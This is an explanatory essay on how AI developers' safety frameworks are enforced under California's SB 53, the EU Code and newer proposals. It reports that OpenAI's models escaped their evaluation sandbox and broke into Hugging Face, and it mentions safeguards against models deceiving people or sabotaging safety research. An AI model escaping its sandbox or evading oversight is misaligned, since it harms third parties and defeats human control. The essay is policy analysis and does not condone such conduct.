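California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the act, developers write their own safety rules and the state can penalise them for not following those rules. An earlier bill would have required safety testing of some models before release, but OpenAI and other large technology companies strongly opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

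Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the main ones. A developer must:

1. publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights;
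2. follow that framework;
3. review it at least once a year, and publish any "material modification" with a justification within 30 days;
4. publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part;
5. send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
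6. avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though it has a defence if it spoke reasonably and in good faith.

The fourth duty sets a deadline, which the White House commitments lacked. If SB 53 had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google would probably have had to publish a report that day.

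In April 2025, OpenAI made outside audits optional and left this out of its change log. The third duty would have required it to justify the change if the change was material. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define "material modification". The law also lets a developer publish its reasons after the new rule is in use. Anthropic's policy is stricter on timing and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

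Under SB 53, the developer still decides almost everything of substance. It must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law does not specify the thresholds or what must happen when a model crosses one. Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment without breaking the law, since it published both the new policy and its reasons.

### What a violation costs

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. This penalty may change little. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay would cost a company $600 million and breaking its promise would cost $150 million, so it would save $450 million by breaking the promise. A court would have to find 450 separate violations, each at the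 maximum penalty, to cancel that gain. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal documents, which might deter the company more than the fine.

A company can now be fined for breaking a rule in its framework, but it only has to give an explanation if it rewrites the rule. This gives a company that expects trouble complying a new reason to amend its framework early. The same incentive may explain why corporate climate targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure.

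The state may also never learn about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable to SB 53. It treats the law as a way to produce evidence for better laws later, because rules written too early may entrench bad methods. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but the report also says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

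### Did OpenAI break the law with GPT-5.3-Codex?

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. For models with High cyber capability, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore violated the law.

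Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in the model.

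OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense. A model that can hack but cannot sustain a long task is less likely to carry out a long attack that nobody ordered. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes for one. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

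OpenAI also published its clarification together with the model that needed it. If the ordinary reading of the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI loosened the rule just when it applied, by reinterpreting the text instead of amending it. If the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI could have fixed the wording before the launch, as the Midas Project argued. Either way, a company should not benefit in court from having written an unclear rule, because that would give every developer a reason to write one.

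The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding or penalty appears to have followed by early December, and the accusation remains unproven. No court has yet ruled on how closely a developer must follow its own framework.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law makes developers notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until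 after Governor Newsom signed it.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. Bonta's office also said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

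Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Either could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it had produced since July.

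If Bonta wins, older laws may protect voluntary promises better than SB 53 does, because a company's past public statements stay on record even after it rewrites its framework. The suit would not help much against re-decoupling, however, because a company that announces it is dropping a promise has not misled anyone about its current conduct. After such a ruling, a cautious lawyer might also advise the company to promise less.

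### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, is designed much like California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework but can still choose and amend its thresholds. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which will be responsible for reading the frameworks even if no whistleblower complains. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

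Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which address the verification gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in California's law. An auditor can ask for test records and compare them with what the framework required. Nobody did this officially for GPT-5.3-Codex. But a compliance audit only checks whether a company followed its own rules. If a developer replaces "we will test every model" with "we will test models where appropriate", an auditor can only check whether it tested the models it thought appropriate. To catch the loosening, the auditor would have to compare the old and new frameworks and publish the differences.

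The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets more requirements for the content of safety frameworks. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must assess four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It must define levels of risk and say in advance which it would accept. It still chooses most of its own tests and safeguards, but it must record how and why it changes its framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days.

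The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. This would deter the company in the invented example from breaking its promise to save $450 million only if the company thought the chance of that fine was above 75% (450/600).

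A company can leave the Code, but the AI Act would still apply to it. It would then have to prove to the Commission in some other way that it was managing the same risks, which is more work and less certain to succeed. None of the American laws place such a burden on a company that rewrites its framework.

### One document for the law and another for everything else

SB 53 requires a developer to follow "its own frontier AI framework", but that framework need not be the developer's best-known safety policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to comply with the law.

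OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU Code. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI still uses the voluntary Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two differ in scope, and the voluntary one is not always broader.

| Subject | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
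|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that meet the legal definitions | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds |
| Severe harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Persuasion | Included as harmful manipulation, with an approach OpenAI calls exploratory | Left out since April 2025 |
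| Models used only inside OpenAI | Included in some cases, for risks of evading oversight | Has rules for High cyber models in large-scale internal use, and for Critical models during development |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" to the model's abilities and how OpenAI releases it | Include protection against misalignment for High cyber models used widely inside OpenAI |

Outside rules can restore coverage of a risk that a company has dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but three months later the EU Code required signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI now covers the subject again in its legal document. The restored version is weak, because OpenAI says that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Still, OpenAI must cover the subject as long as it remains a signatory.

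The division makes the other differences harder to enforce. The framework that SB 53 covers has a section on safeguards, but it does not repeat the rule behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If OpenAI released a similar model today without the safeguards against misalignment, critics could accuse it of breaking the Preparedness Framework but would have more trouble showing that it had broken the SB 53 framework. The ban on misleading statements might still apply, since it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore cannot safely claim to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, but it can change that document without giving the state a justification.

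Williams and Freund noted in March 2026 that Anthropic had recently published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Calvin called the framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, this gap is significant, because Anthropic's research threshold concerns models that do much of their work inside the company. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz took it as evidence that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real", and expected that companies could treat mandatory risk reports the same way.

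Amodei's defence has some force, because if every sentence of an ambitious policy could lead to a fine, a company would write fewer and vaguer sentences, and the public would learn less about its plans. But the arrangement gives the least legal protection to the promises most likely to constrain a company. Lawmakers could correct this without making every published policy binding, by specifying what a legal framework must contain, as the EU Code partly does.

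### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A contract can protect a safety rule because neither party can change the contract alone. A hospital that buys an AI system could require the developer to keep its safety framework at least as strict as on the day of signing, and could sue or stop paying if the developer weakened it. This works only if the customer wants the rule, and in early 2026 one of Anthropic's customers wanted the company to remove its rules.

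In July 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a private supplier should not add its own limits.

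Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law. Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

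The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The government had mostly used such measures against companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened much more than the $200 million contract, because it could also stop defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's executives told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year.

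Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both decisions were preliminary and did not settle whether the government had acted lawfully.

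The Pentagon later listed eight companies as AI suppliers for classified networks, and Anthropic was not among them. Amodei wrote in the autumn that he did not want to reignite the conflict, but that Anthropic's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future", as quoted in thezvi. By November Anthropic had raised a record sum on the stock market, so investors evidently did not think the damage would ruin the company.

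Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is strong evidence that a company can keep a binding commitment despite serious consequences. It also shows a government deliberately making those consequences worse. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other companies would take its place. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of the deadline, and Google followed in April.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon. The company may have kept its limits on military use because they were easy to understand, and employees and customers could see at once if it gave them up. The pause commitment concerned models that did not exist yet. Or Anthropic's leaders may have believed in the military limits but stopped believing in the pause commitment.

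Governments can also weaken outside protection. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A company can also support politicians who would repeal SB 53.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". It also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his own commitment to embedded evaluators.

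Any signatory could withdraw from the accord, and no court could fine it. It would suffer some bad publicity and perhaps annoy the White House, which matters to a company that wants federal contracts. However, the president has opposed slowing AI development, so he might not object if a company withdrew to move faster. A signatory could also stay in and do very little, because "robust" has no fixed meaning. Publicly claiming to have controls it lacked would be riskier, since that could count as a misleading statement under California law.

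### The proposals of late November

Anthropic supported SB 53 and its equivalents in New York and Illinois, but in June 2026 Amodei said that transparency was no longer enough. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder) reported that he now wanted mandatory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models, much as American regulators must approve aircraft.

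His essay of 30 November developed this into five principles for legislation, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
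- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that companies could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

If Congress passed such a law, no company could withdraw from it, and one that ignored it could lose the right to release or even train a model. That would be a much harsher penalty than those in SB 53. Companies could no longer loosen the thresholds themselves, though they could lobby the agency that set them. The Pentagon dispute suggests that the agency might also give way to a president who wanted faster progress.

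Until Congress acts, Amodei can withdraw the proposal without penalty. Diario TI notes that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company's trial waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require. Anthropic could end the trial with only some embarrassment.

Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause. A weak federal law that replaced state laws could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now. According to Calvin's list in thezvi, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. The essay takes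 a much stronger position than the draft, but the text of the next bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence of what the company wants.

Representative Greg Casar replied to the essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

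OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested common standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, Infocom reported. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

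A limit on perplexity is more precise than one on "significant" help with a weapon, because perplexity is a number. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore formally stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

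OpenAI did not say who would enforce the standards or what part governments would play. Under the proposal, a company could sign up and later leave without any stated penalty.

OpenAI argued that common standards would let a careful company take precautions without falling behind, which is still a good argument. In the invented example, if both companies had to wait three months, customers could not switch to the rival, and the cost of keeping the promise might fall from $600 million to about $30 million. That is well below the $150 million cost of breaking it, so the company would keep the promise even without a fine. But if the rival can leave the agreement and release its model, the cost for the company that stays returns to $600 million.
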